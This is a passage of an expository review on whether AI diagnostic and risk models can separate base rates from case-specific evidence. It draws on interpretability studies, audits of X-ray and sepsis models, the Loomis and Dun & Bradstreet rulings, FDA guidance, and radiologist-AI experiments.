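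A hint is also easier for a model to report than a learned base rate. The model can quote the hint from the prompt in its trace, but it has no text to quote for a learned association between old age and a disease.

### Asking for the base rate itself

No study appears to have asked a model how much the base rate and the case-specific evidence each contributed to a particular answer, and then checked the reply against the model's behaviour. Medical journals may contain such a study, but recent preprints on language models do not seem to. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) uses a judge to mark where a reasoning trace cites a base rate or weighs a prior against new evidence, but this counts mentions and does not measure their influence on the answer.

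The closest experiment is *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026). Four models read a one-sentence document, answered a factual question, and then reported whether the answer came from the document or from their own knowledge. They answered "Tokyo" and credited the document when it named Tokyo as the capital of France, but answered "Paris" and credited their own knowledge when the document was irrelevant. In most conditions, at least 92% of runs followed this pattern, so models can report an obvious source. Afendulev and colleagues excluded the other runs and do not claim that such reports are accurate in general.

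When the document correctly named Paris, the models credited the document, although they would have given the same answer without it. This is another case of overlapping evidence, and forcing a model to choose between two sources hides the overlap. If both the base rate and the scan support a diagnosis, the model would need to report two numbers.

Those numbers would not show how much new evidence it takes to change the prior. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), nine models estimated how often a coin lands heads after learning the results of 64 tosses, then saw more tosses. The researchers used the change in the estimates to calculate how many new tosses the earlier belief counted for. The correct number is 64, but the results ranged from 20 to 53 when the prompt had listed every toss and from 9 to 151 when it had given only the totals. Two models could therefore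 both report a prior of 2% and respond very differently to the hospital's next hundred patients.

The missing experiment would be a small addition to Li and Rui's test with the professors. A tester could describe the same patient to a model twice, with a stated base rate of 2% and then 20%, and ask each time for its prior, likelihood ratio and final probability. If the model reported priors of 2% and 20% and the same likelihood ratio, but the odds implied by its final probability only tripled instead of rising about 12-fold, its account of its own reasoning would be wrong.

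## Measurements inside the model

Researchers who have a copy of a model can examine the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer, so they do not have to rely on its stated reasons. If some of those numbers represented the base rate and others the weight of evidence, software could read both and display them beside the diagnosis.

### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A language model passes each piece of text, or token, through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands, called activations. A direction is a pattern of change across that list, such as the average difference between a model's activations on polite and rude texts.

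A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from activations, for example whether a text is rude. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three vision-language models pictures of animals altered to have the wrong number of legs. The models almost never counted the legs correctly. The researchers then trained an image generator on ordinary pictures and had it redraw the altered ones from the models' final-layer activations. The redrawn animals had the altered number of legs in 93% to 98% of cases, so the models failed to use evidence that their activations contained.

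Researchers test whether a model uses some information by changing its activations while it runs. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations and observe the output. They can also copy activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another.

### The belief-dynamics model

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that a formula much like Bayes' rule predicts how a model responds to examples and to steering. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various things, some of them typical of a psychopath or a narcissist. The prompt first gave up to 128 similar questions, with the answers such a person would give. The researchers also steered the model along a direction that they had calculated from contrasting answers. Their formula is

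log odds = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

The odds are those of an answer that fits the personality. The strength of the steering is m, and the parameter a converts it into log odds. The constant b is the log odds with no steering and no examples, so it acts as the prior. N is the number of examples, γ sets how much they count, and α makes each new example count for less than the one before.

Suppose b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, using natural logarithms. The table shows the probability of a matching answer without steering and with steering that adds 2 to the log odds.

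| Examples in the prompt | No steering | Steering adds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 98% | 99.8% |

Sixteen examples bring the unsteered model to even odds, while the steered model needs only four.

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues fitted its four constants at some steering strengths and predicted the model's average behaviour at others. Across five personalities, the predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average. The predicted number of examples needed to reach even odds correlated at 0.97 with the actual number. The formula did about as well on two other small models and on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. It was somewhat less accurate (0.87) for traits that the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science. The formula no longer held under very strong steering, which pushed the answers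 towards 50% whatever the examples. In some models, steering had no clear effect.

This is the closest result so far to showing a split between prior and evidence inside a model. The equation has the same form as Bayes' rule in log odds, with b as the prior log odds and the last term as the weight of evidence. Steering also shifted the log odds by about the same amount regardless of how many examples were in the prompt, as a change in the prior should.

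Behaviour that fits a sum does not prove that the model stores the parts separately. The model could keep one running total, to which both steering and examples add, and the parts could not be recovered from that total. Bigelow and colleagues estimated b from the model's answers, not from its activations. They interpret steering as a change in the prior because its effect does not depend on the prompt, but the formula would fit equally well if steering added a fixed amount of evidence.

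The formula's terms also differ from their clinical counterparts. The constant b is the model's inclination to answer like a psychopath, not a frequency in any population. The evidence term counts repeated examples and does not weigh different findings about one patient. The formula describes averages over many questions, so it can't separate a single answer into a base rate and case-specific evidence.

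A later paper, *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026), found two mechanisms behind one such curve. The researchers arranged words in a grid or a ring and generated long sequences by moving at random between neighbouring words. They gave these sequences to Llama-3.1-8B, which had to continue with a valid neighbour. They then fitted a version of the belief-dynamics formula to the model's accuracy and found a lower prior for the grid, which takes more information to describe than the ring. This suggests that the model infers which arrangement produced the sequence, but it could also do well by copying word pairs from earlier in the prompt.

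When the researchers copied late-layer activations from a grid prompt into a ring prompt, the preference for grid neighbours transferred almost completely. The preference included pairs of words that had never been adjacent in the ring prompt, which copying from that prompt can't explain. But the effect on those pairs appeared only in later layers, and steering affected them much less. The researchers concluded that the model probably both infers the arrangement and copies pairs.

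### How models choose between the prompt and memory

More researchers have studied a related choice, between using information in the prompt and using information learned in training. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement such as "The capital of France is London" and asked for the capital. They instructed the model either to use the statement or to ignore it. A model passed only if it answered "London" under the first instruction and "Paris" under the second.

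After fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B passed 95% of the time. Minder and colleagues then looked for a single direction in one layer that could replace the instruction. Where u is the direction, scaled to length 1, their intervention was

new activations = old activations − (component along u) + c × u

Setting c to 6 made the model follow the prompt, and setting it to −6 made it answer from memory. With no instruction, these settings produced the right pair of answers 83% of the time. The same direction produced the right pair 73% of the time in a version of the model without the fine-tuning. The researchers found similar directions in a Gemma and a Mistral model.

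Bayes' rule needs both sources, but the control selects one and discards the other. The control worked better when the model could copy the answer from the prompt than when the model had to calculate the answer from information in the prompt. Minder and colleagues suggest that future tests should require models to combine the two sources.

*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) tests whether unedited models rely on such directions. The test prompts made a false claim with either high authority ("The grass is definitely purple") or low authority ("There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple"). The researchers found the direction that separated high from low authority in other prompts, whose claims were true. Then they swapped the activation values along that direction, at eight layers, between paired test prompts with the same false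 claim. Unlike ordinary steering, this swap uses only values the model itself produced.

Their measure adds the effects of the two swaps, from high to low and from low to high, so a perfect exchange would score 200%. The exchange scored 68% in a Qwen model, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while random directions scored close to zero. On average, each swap therefore reproduced between 15% and 34% of the effect of authority. The directions contribute to the choice, but they don't account for most of that effect.

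The directions also transferred poorly between tasks. On questions about materials, a direction learned from colour questions closed 9% of the gap between high and low authority, compared with 57% for one learned from materials questions. On colour questions, the direction learned from materials closed 21% of the gap, compared with 74% for the one learned from colours. A meter calibrated on chest X-rays might similarly fail on skin lesions.

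In another test, Shih and colleagues learned a direction from questions about US states and applied it to questions about countries, and vice versa. The direction distinguished high from low authority almost perfectly, but changing it had almost no effect on the answers. They changed only one layer at a time in this test, which may partly explain the result.

Afendulev and colleagues examined how their models produced reports of whether an answer came from a document or from memory. After a model had answered, but before they asked it for the source, they removed or replaced the model's stored activations for the document. The reports never changed. When they replaced the stored activations for the question and answer with those from a run that had used a different source, every report changed to match that run.

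Something in those activations therefore determines the report, and it may also affect the answer. Steering along a related direction while the model was answering switched the source of 51% to 85% of answers, against the model's instructions. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a meter, but the researchers could not tell whether the activations reflect the model's use of the document or only the availability of a relevant one.

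### Why a remembered fact is not a base rate

The base rate and the case-specific evidence can each come from either the model's memory or the prompt, as the table shows for the general clinic, so the source of a piece of information doesn't determine which kind it is.

| | Learned in training | Stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How common the disease is in the text the model read | "2% of our patients have this disease" |
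| Case-specific evidence | How much more common an abnormal test is among the ill | This patient's abnormal test |

To weigh the test result, the model needs the result from the prompt and the likelihood ratio from training. If the prompt also gives the hospital's base rate, a measurement that attributed the whole answer to the prompt would not separate that rate from the patient's findings.

A base rate also differs from a remembered fact in how the model should use it. The model has to choose between "Paris" and "London" as answers, but it should combine a 2% base rate with an abnormal test result because the correct answer depends on both.

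### Probes that judge one answer

A probe could serve a user only if it worked on the answer in front of them. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, built one that reads a single response and predicts whether it came from the prompt or from memory. They created the training data in four steps:

1. Take a passage from Wikipedia and choose a name in it.
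2. Ask the model questions to find out whether it knows the name without the passage.
3. If it does, delete the name from the passage, so that the model has to remember it. If not, leave the name in, so that the model has to read it.
4. Ask the model to supply the name, and record its activations as it answers.

The best probes scored 0.96 on new passages, where 1 is perfect and both kinds of answer count equally. Classifiers given only the words of the passages scored about 0.66, so the activations added a lot of information. The probes' scores fell to between 0.77 and 0.81 when the prompt contradicted the model's memory, which never happened in the training data.

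The probe is the closest thing to a measurement for a single case, but it labels the answer's source rather than measuring each source's share. If it is 80% confident that an answer came from the prompt, that doesn't mean 80% of the answer did. Each training case allowed only one source, so the probe was never trained on a mixture. When both sources contained the answer, it labeled the prompt as the source 87% of the time, and Brink and colleagues had no independent way to check whether that was right. Each language model also needs its own probe.

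### Mirage Probes

*Mirage Probes* applies probes to the mirage effect, in which vision-language models answer questions about images they never received. The researchers wanted to know whether a model that did receive an image had used it. As they could not observe this directly, they ran each question with and without the image and labelled the with-image response by comparing the two:

- It was mirage-like if both runs gave the same answer in similar words (a similarity score above 0.7).
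- It was not mirage-like if the model, when run without the image, said that it was uncertain or could not answer.
- Otherwise it was ambiguous, and the researchers left it out.

GPT-4o-mini also reworded each question four times. Some questions produced a mirage-like response in one wording but not in another. Training on such pairs made it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising the topic.

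The table gives the accuracy of three classifiers trained on these pairs, where guessing would score 50%. One is a probe that uses only the activations from the run with the image. Another is a probe that uses the difference between the activations with and without the image. The third classifier uses only the words of the response.

| Model and test | One run | Difference between two runs | Words only |
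|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, radiology | 75% | 97% | 62% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, college subjects | 65% | 91% | 58% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, medical exams | 68% | 71% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B, radiology | 72% | 96% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B, college subjects | 58% | 79% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B, medical exams | 57% | 76% | 45% |

The probe that compares two runs is much more accurate, but it has an unfair advantage. The label depends on what the model said without the image, and the activations from that run probably reveal whether the model declined to answer. The probe also has little practical use, since a hospital that has already run the model without the image can compare the two answers directly.

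A user could use the one-run probe, but it is too inaccurate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are mirage-like and the probe classifies 75% of each kind correctly. It would correctly flag 75 responses and wrongly flag 225, so only a quarter of its warnings would be right. The labels are imperfect too, since matching answers are only weak evidence that the model ignored the image.

The researchers suggest that mirages have two mechanisms. In one, which they call textual bias, the model answers from the wording of the question and ignores visual information. In the other, the spurious image, it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answers as if it had seen it. To measure how much the wording helps, they introduced the Prior Harnessing Index:

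PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

The score resembles pointwise V-information, but it measures what the question adds to an empty prompt, not what the image adds to the question. For Ovis2.5-2B, it averaged 1.20 on the college questions, 0.30 on the medical exams and −0.41 on the radiology questions. If the logarithms are natural, the wording of a typical college question roughly tripled the probability of the correct answer, while that of a typical radiology question cut it by a third.

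Mirage-like responses were still common on the radiology questions. Among the questions that produced them, GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the radiology questions as unanswerable without the image, compared with 58% of the college questions and 50% of the exam questions. The researchers infer that radiology mirages come mostly from spurious images.

That inference is weak, because the index measures only whether the wording helps the model reach the correct answer. A model that answered "no" to every question about pneumonia would be relying on a textual bias, but it would score badly whenever the correct answer was "yes". The researchers present the two mechanisms as a hypothesis and describe their evidence as correlational. The index also can't help with a new patient, because calculating it requires knowing the correct answer.

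### What a meter for a single case would need

A meter for one patient would have to report the prior log odds for a named reference class and the weight of evidence. The two should add up to the model's final log odds. The meter would also need access to the model's activations. All the experiments described here used open models, but a hospital that rents a commercial model would depend on the vendor to run the meter.

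Developers could train the meter on problems like those of Shao and colleagues, whose correct prior and weight of evidence are known. The two would have to vary independently, because otherwise the meter could estimate one from the other. Changing the stated base rate from 2% to 20% should then raise the meter's prior by 10.9 decibans and leave its weight of evidence unchanged.

The meter would also have to measure something the model uses. To test this, developers could copy the activations that represent the prior from the 20% prompt into the 2% prompt. If the model relies on them, its final log odds should rise by the same 10.9 decibans. Developers would have to repeat both tests on diseases that weren't in the training problems, since Shih and colleagues' directions lost most of their effect on a new task.

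Priors learned in training are harder to test because their correct values don't appear in any prompt. Developers could compare the meter's reading with the model's average output over a specified group of patients, but the model might not calculate anything that corresponds to that average.

If the model had learned only that older patients with an abnormal test have the disease about 20% of the time, and never calculated the 2% or the factor of 12, measurements inside the model could not detect either number.

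## Records from hospitals, courts and regulators

An auditor with records of real cases can look for a base rate in a model's output without examining the model's internals. The usual method is to regroup the cases, for example by hospital or time of prediction, and check whether the predictions are still accurate. Two older studies of X-ray software show how much this can reveal.

### X-rays that identified the hospital

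Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays drawn from a set of 158,323 images from three US hospital systems. The records showed pneumonia in 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from a network in Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker, since most of its images came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for inpatients too unstable to move. Its labels were also looser, because they counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

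The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861, because 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the images without pneumonia.

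To use that rule, the network would have to detect which hospital an image came from. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of images from both hospitals. This shows that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. Zech and colleagues therefore built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the way those cases were split between the hospitals varied.

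| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at those two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did better at the hospitals in its training data as the gap in base rates widened. Since the researchers set the rates themselves, this is good evidence that the gap caused the network to rely on which hospital an image came from. The decline in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

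It was reasonable to use the hospital to predict pneumonia, because the odds of pneumonia are about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai as at the NIH. A forecaster who ignored that difference would do worse at both. But the base rate is useless in a third hospital, and it misleads a doctor who thinks the output describes only the patient's lungs. A doctor at Mount Sinai who already expects a lot of pneumonia would count the base rate twice.

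A model trained at a single hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

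### A fracture detector that lost its accuracy

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) examines whether a model had detected fractures or only the circumstances in which they occur. The model was used on 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture, and it detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. Models using the same kind of image features also predicted all 19 other variables tested, including the scanner model, which they identified perfectly, and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority, which they predicted with an AUC of 0.79.

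The researchers then compared the 207 fracture images in their test set with about as many fracture-free images, chosen to be increasingly similar in other respects.

| How they chose the fracture-free images | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same mix of age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar in scanner, department, priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

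After the last step, the model could not distinguish a broken hip from an intact one. It had apparently been estimating how common fractures are among similar patients handled the same way. A model given only the hospital variables scored 0.89, better than the image model.

Some of these variables, such as a recent fall, are facts about the patient, and most disclosures would count them as case-specific evidence. But a doctor who has spoken to the patient already knows about the fall. Badgeley and colleagues worried that the doctor could not tell "how much of the CNN's prediction is new evidence or redundant information" (a CNN is a neural network for images).

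A simulated doctor combined the model's output with the patient variables through naive Bayes, which treats the two as independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the image and the patient variables together. The loss is small, but AUC measures only how well a method ranks patients. Double counting mainly makes probabilities too extreme, which AUC does not measure.

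This failure was found in one model and dataset, and other fracture detectors may not share it. The researchers shrank each image to 299 by 299 pixels and reduced it to ten numbers, which may have removed most signs of a fracture. When they ran a similar test on a model by Gale and colleagues, its AUC stayed at 0.99. That model was trained on far more fractures and used higher-resolution close-ups of the hip, although its patients could be matched on fewer variables. Matching also cannot show which variable the Mount Sinai model relied on, since scanner, department and urgency tend to be correlated.

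### How a heat map would present the hospital's base rate

Developers often display attribution scores for an image as a heat map, which colours the regions that contributed most to the output. The pneumonia network received only pixels, so a heat map would have to show the effect of the hospital's base rate as a contribution from some part of the patient's X-ray.

Zech and colleagues made heat maps for the network that identified the hospital. The corners of the image contributed strongly, as did the metal tokens that technicians place there to mark left and right. But in a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 out of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A pneumonia model could therefore identify the hospital from pixels over the lungs. A radiologist would be suspicious if the model highlighted a metal token, but would reasonably take a highlighted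 area of lung for a sign of disease.

The choice of baseline makes this worse. Suppose a Mount Sinai X-ray contains no evidence about pneumonia either way, and the model recognises the hospital and predicts its base rate of 34%. Measured against the 10% rate across both hospitals, the pixels seem to have multiplied the odds of pneumonia by about 4.5, but they would contribute nothing if the baseline used only Mount Sinai images.

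Feature scores for tabular data have a similar weakness. "Priority order: yes" would appear with its score among facts about the patient, although that entry records a doctor's decision.

### A sepsis alert that followed the doctors

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) audited the Epic sepsis model, which many US hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The audit focused mainly on doctors' decisions. It covered 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, and sepsis occurred in 4.9% of them. The model produced a score every 20 minutes, and the hospital sent an alert when the score reached six out of 100.

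The researchers calculated the model's accuracy three times. They first used all its scores, then only those from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, and finally only those from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Any of these orders suggests that the clinicians already suspected sepsis.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
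|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same as the base rate for all patients, so an alert at that stage had a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.

The model's inputs include antibiotic orders. An order raises the probability of sepsis, so a correct statistical split would list it as case-specific evidence, perhaps with a large weight. But the order reflects the suspicion of the doctor who placed it, so it gives that doctor no new information. Even a disclosure that separated the base rate from the evidence perfectly would mislead this doctor unless it also identified which evidence was new to them.

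The audit does not prove that the model copied the doctors, because earlier predictions also rely on less data. The median number of clinical orders was 22 before the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time patients met the criteria. To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47, so lack of data could explain much of the drop. The scoring method may also have contributed. It used each patient's highest score up to the cut-off, and patients without sepsis probably had more time to reach a high one.

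According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic responded that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and published positive effects on patient outcomes. That could be true even if the audit is right, since a reminder might help staff on a busy ward act on a suspicion that somebody already has.

Patients may meet the formal criteria for sepsis too late for those criteria to be a useful prediction target. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition that many developers use to label their training data. A model trained to predict when patients will meet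 that definition can learn a great deal from what doctors do in the preceding hours.

A more recent audit, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026), compares 86,884 hospital encounters from before clinicians could see a sepsis model's scores with 14,254 from afterwards. Its outcomes include deaths, long stays and antibiotic use. This comparison addresses whether the model helps patients in practice, but the later period ran only from late August to December 2024, so a seasonal change in infections could look like an effect of the model. The audit also can't show whether any benefit came from new evidence about patients or from prompting doctors to act on what they already knew.

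### The Loomis warning

Courts have had to decide how much a defendant or customer may learn about a score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges. COMPAS rated him high on all three risk scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed sentences that included six years in prison.

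Loomis argued that a sentence based on group data violated his right to an individualised one. His expert witness compared COMPAS to the way insurers assess groups of drivers. The expert added that the judge did not know the tool's reference class, such as whether it had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Because the developer treated the weights as a trade secret, Loomis could check his recorded answers, such as 12 previous arrests, but not how much each one counted.

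The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score along with other information but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Nor may the score be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The court also required any pre-sentence report containing a score to include a written warning. The warning must explain that scores based on group data can identify "groups of high-risk offenders" but "not a particular high-risk individual". It must also cover four other points:

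- The developer has kept the weighting of factors secret.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and did not design it for sentencing.

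The ruling does not require the base rate to be separated from case-specific evidence, or the individual score to be explained. The warning is the same for every defendant, so it gives no reoffending rate for any group and does not identify the answers that raised a particular person's score. Its contrast between groups and individuals is also doubtful if, as Schauer argued, individual judgments are generalisations too. A judge who reads the warning knows that the score deserves less weight, but not how much less. The number of Wisconsin offenders with the same score and the share who reoffended would be more useful.

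The parties also disagreed about whether sex was part of the evidence or part of the reference class. Loomis said that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor. The state said that COMPAS assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. If the scores rank people within their own sex, a woman with an 8 is less likely to reoffend than a man with an 8, because men reoffend more often on average. The court did not settle which account was correct. It held that using sex made the tool more accurate and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on sex.

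The case offers little evidence of how the score affected the sentence. The trial judge later said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. But he had cited the risk assessment when ruling out probation. A judge's account of what would have happened is open to the same doubt as a language model's account of its reasons, and nobody can test it by sentencing Loomis again without the score.

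The ruling could not show whether the warning would change later sentences. The law professor Christopher Slobogin doubted that it would, saying in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that a high score would still make a minimum sentence much less likely, whatever the instructions. Comparing sentences before and after July 2016 would help test his informed prediction, but other changes in sentencing could affect the results. Randomly assigning judges to read the same case file with or without the warning would be a cleaner test.

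### The European right to an explanation

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, gave individuals more access to information about automated decisions. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The company that produced the assessment told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the result it had given the phone company.

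The court held that EU data protection law entitles someone in CK's position to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" means the explanation must match how the data was really processed. If the two results did differ, the company would have to explain why. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so sending the customer a complex formula is not enough. A company also cannot rely on a blanket exemption for trade secrets. It has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

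The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. Such a counterfactual explanation would not require the company to state a base rate or the weight of the evidence.

The omission matters in a case like CK's. An expert appointed by the Austrian court listed date of birth, address and sex among the data the company should disclose. A score built mainly from such facts is close to a base rate for people of the same age and sex in the same area. CK could learn from a counterfactual that she would have passed at another address, but not that the company had judged her largely by how other people at her address pay their bills. A national court could perhaps require that information as one of the "principles" applied, but the judgment does not specify this.

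Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a related right for people significantly affected by a decision that used the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. They can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Most diagnostic software falls outside the article because the Act classifies medical devices as high-risk under a different list. The explanation of the system's role covers how the organisation used the output, and so how the decision was divided between person and machine. It doesn't have to separate base rates from case-specific evidence.

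As adopted in 2024, the Act applies Article 86 from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements are in a different chapter, so postponing them would not automatically postpone Article 86. Anyone relying on the right can check the current wording of Article 113, which sets the dates.

### What the FDA asks doctors to be able to review

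The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, explains which software for health professionals is not regulated as a medical device. Under US law, such software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's decisions about care. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

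The guidance is not binding. Software that fails a condition is still legal, but it counts as a device. X-ray models like those at Mount Sinai fail the first condition, even if their output comes with a good explanation.

For software that could qualify, the fourth condition comes closer than the court rulings to requiring that base rates be separated from case-specific evidence. The law firm Frier Levitt reports that the FDA recommends identifying the intended patient population and the required inputs, and explaining in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the software should also give the professional relevant information about the patient and point out what is known and unknown. According to another article in the same publication, the FDA will also consider how automated the software is and whether the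 decision is urgent, which could count against a sepsis alert.

These recommendations cover the reference class and the facts of the case, but not the base rate or how much those facts change the odds. A developer could follow them by naming adult inpatients as the population and displaying a patient's lactate result, without disclosing that about 5% of such patients develop sepsis or how much the result raised this patient's odds.

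## Experiments on whether such information helps people judge AI advice

A correct split between the base rate and the case-specific evidence is useful only if seeing it helps people make better decisions. Most experiments on AI advice give people a single probability or recommendation, so they show how people combine an AI output with what they already know. Fewer test whether extra information about the output helps.

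### Radiologists with and without AI predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists also saw an AI system's probabilities for various abnormalities, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

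The AI system, CheXpert, had learned from about 224,000 chest X-rays and used only the image. The researchers told the radiologists this and showed them 50 example cases with the AI's output. They then ran the experiment in three ways:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 in each of the four conditions, and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart, so that they would forget the earlier readings.
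- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as closeness to the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The main results held when they set the standard in several other ways.

The AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The best combination of each radiologist's estimate with the AI's would have raised the AUC to 0.88. When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their average accuracy did not improve and they took about 4% longer.

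The clinical history did reduce the radiologists' average error, by 4%. This small gain shows that they can use information the AI lacks. For example, a shadow on the lung is more likely to be cancer if the patient has no cough, and an X-ray does not show whether the patient has one.

The AI's average effect was close to zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when its predicted probability of a condition was near zero, and worse when that probability was in the middle of the range. Someone who correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own assessment would not do worse, on average, for having more information.

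### Counting the same X-ray twice

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the cases that the same radiologist had read both with and without the AI:

log odds with the AI = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's figure + d × log odds without the AI

If a radiologist combined their own opinion with the AI's figure perfectly, b and d would both be 1, and the likelihood ratio would allow for what the radiologist had already seen. The best-fitting version had b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's figure about a quarter of its full weight and their own opinion nearly full weight. The researchers call this automation neglect.

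The best-fitting version also treated the AI's figure and the radiologist's opinion as independent, even though both came from the same X-ray. This second error is the one that can make the AI's help harmful.

Suppose that 10% of patients have an opacity, a shadow on the lung. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray and estimates a 40% chance of an opacity, while the AI estimates 30%. If 35% of patients with this pair of estimates have an opacity, the AI's estimate should lower the radiologist's slightly, from 40% to 35%. But the AI's 30% is well above the 10% base rate, so on its own it multiplies the odds of an opacity by 3.9. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence therefore raises the estimate, counting the same shadow twice.

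| | Probability of an opacity |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 40% |
| AI alone | 30% |
| Correct combination | 35% |
| AI treated as independent and given full weight | 72% |
| AI treated as independent, with the estimated weights | 50% |

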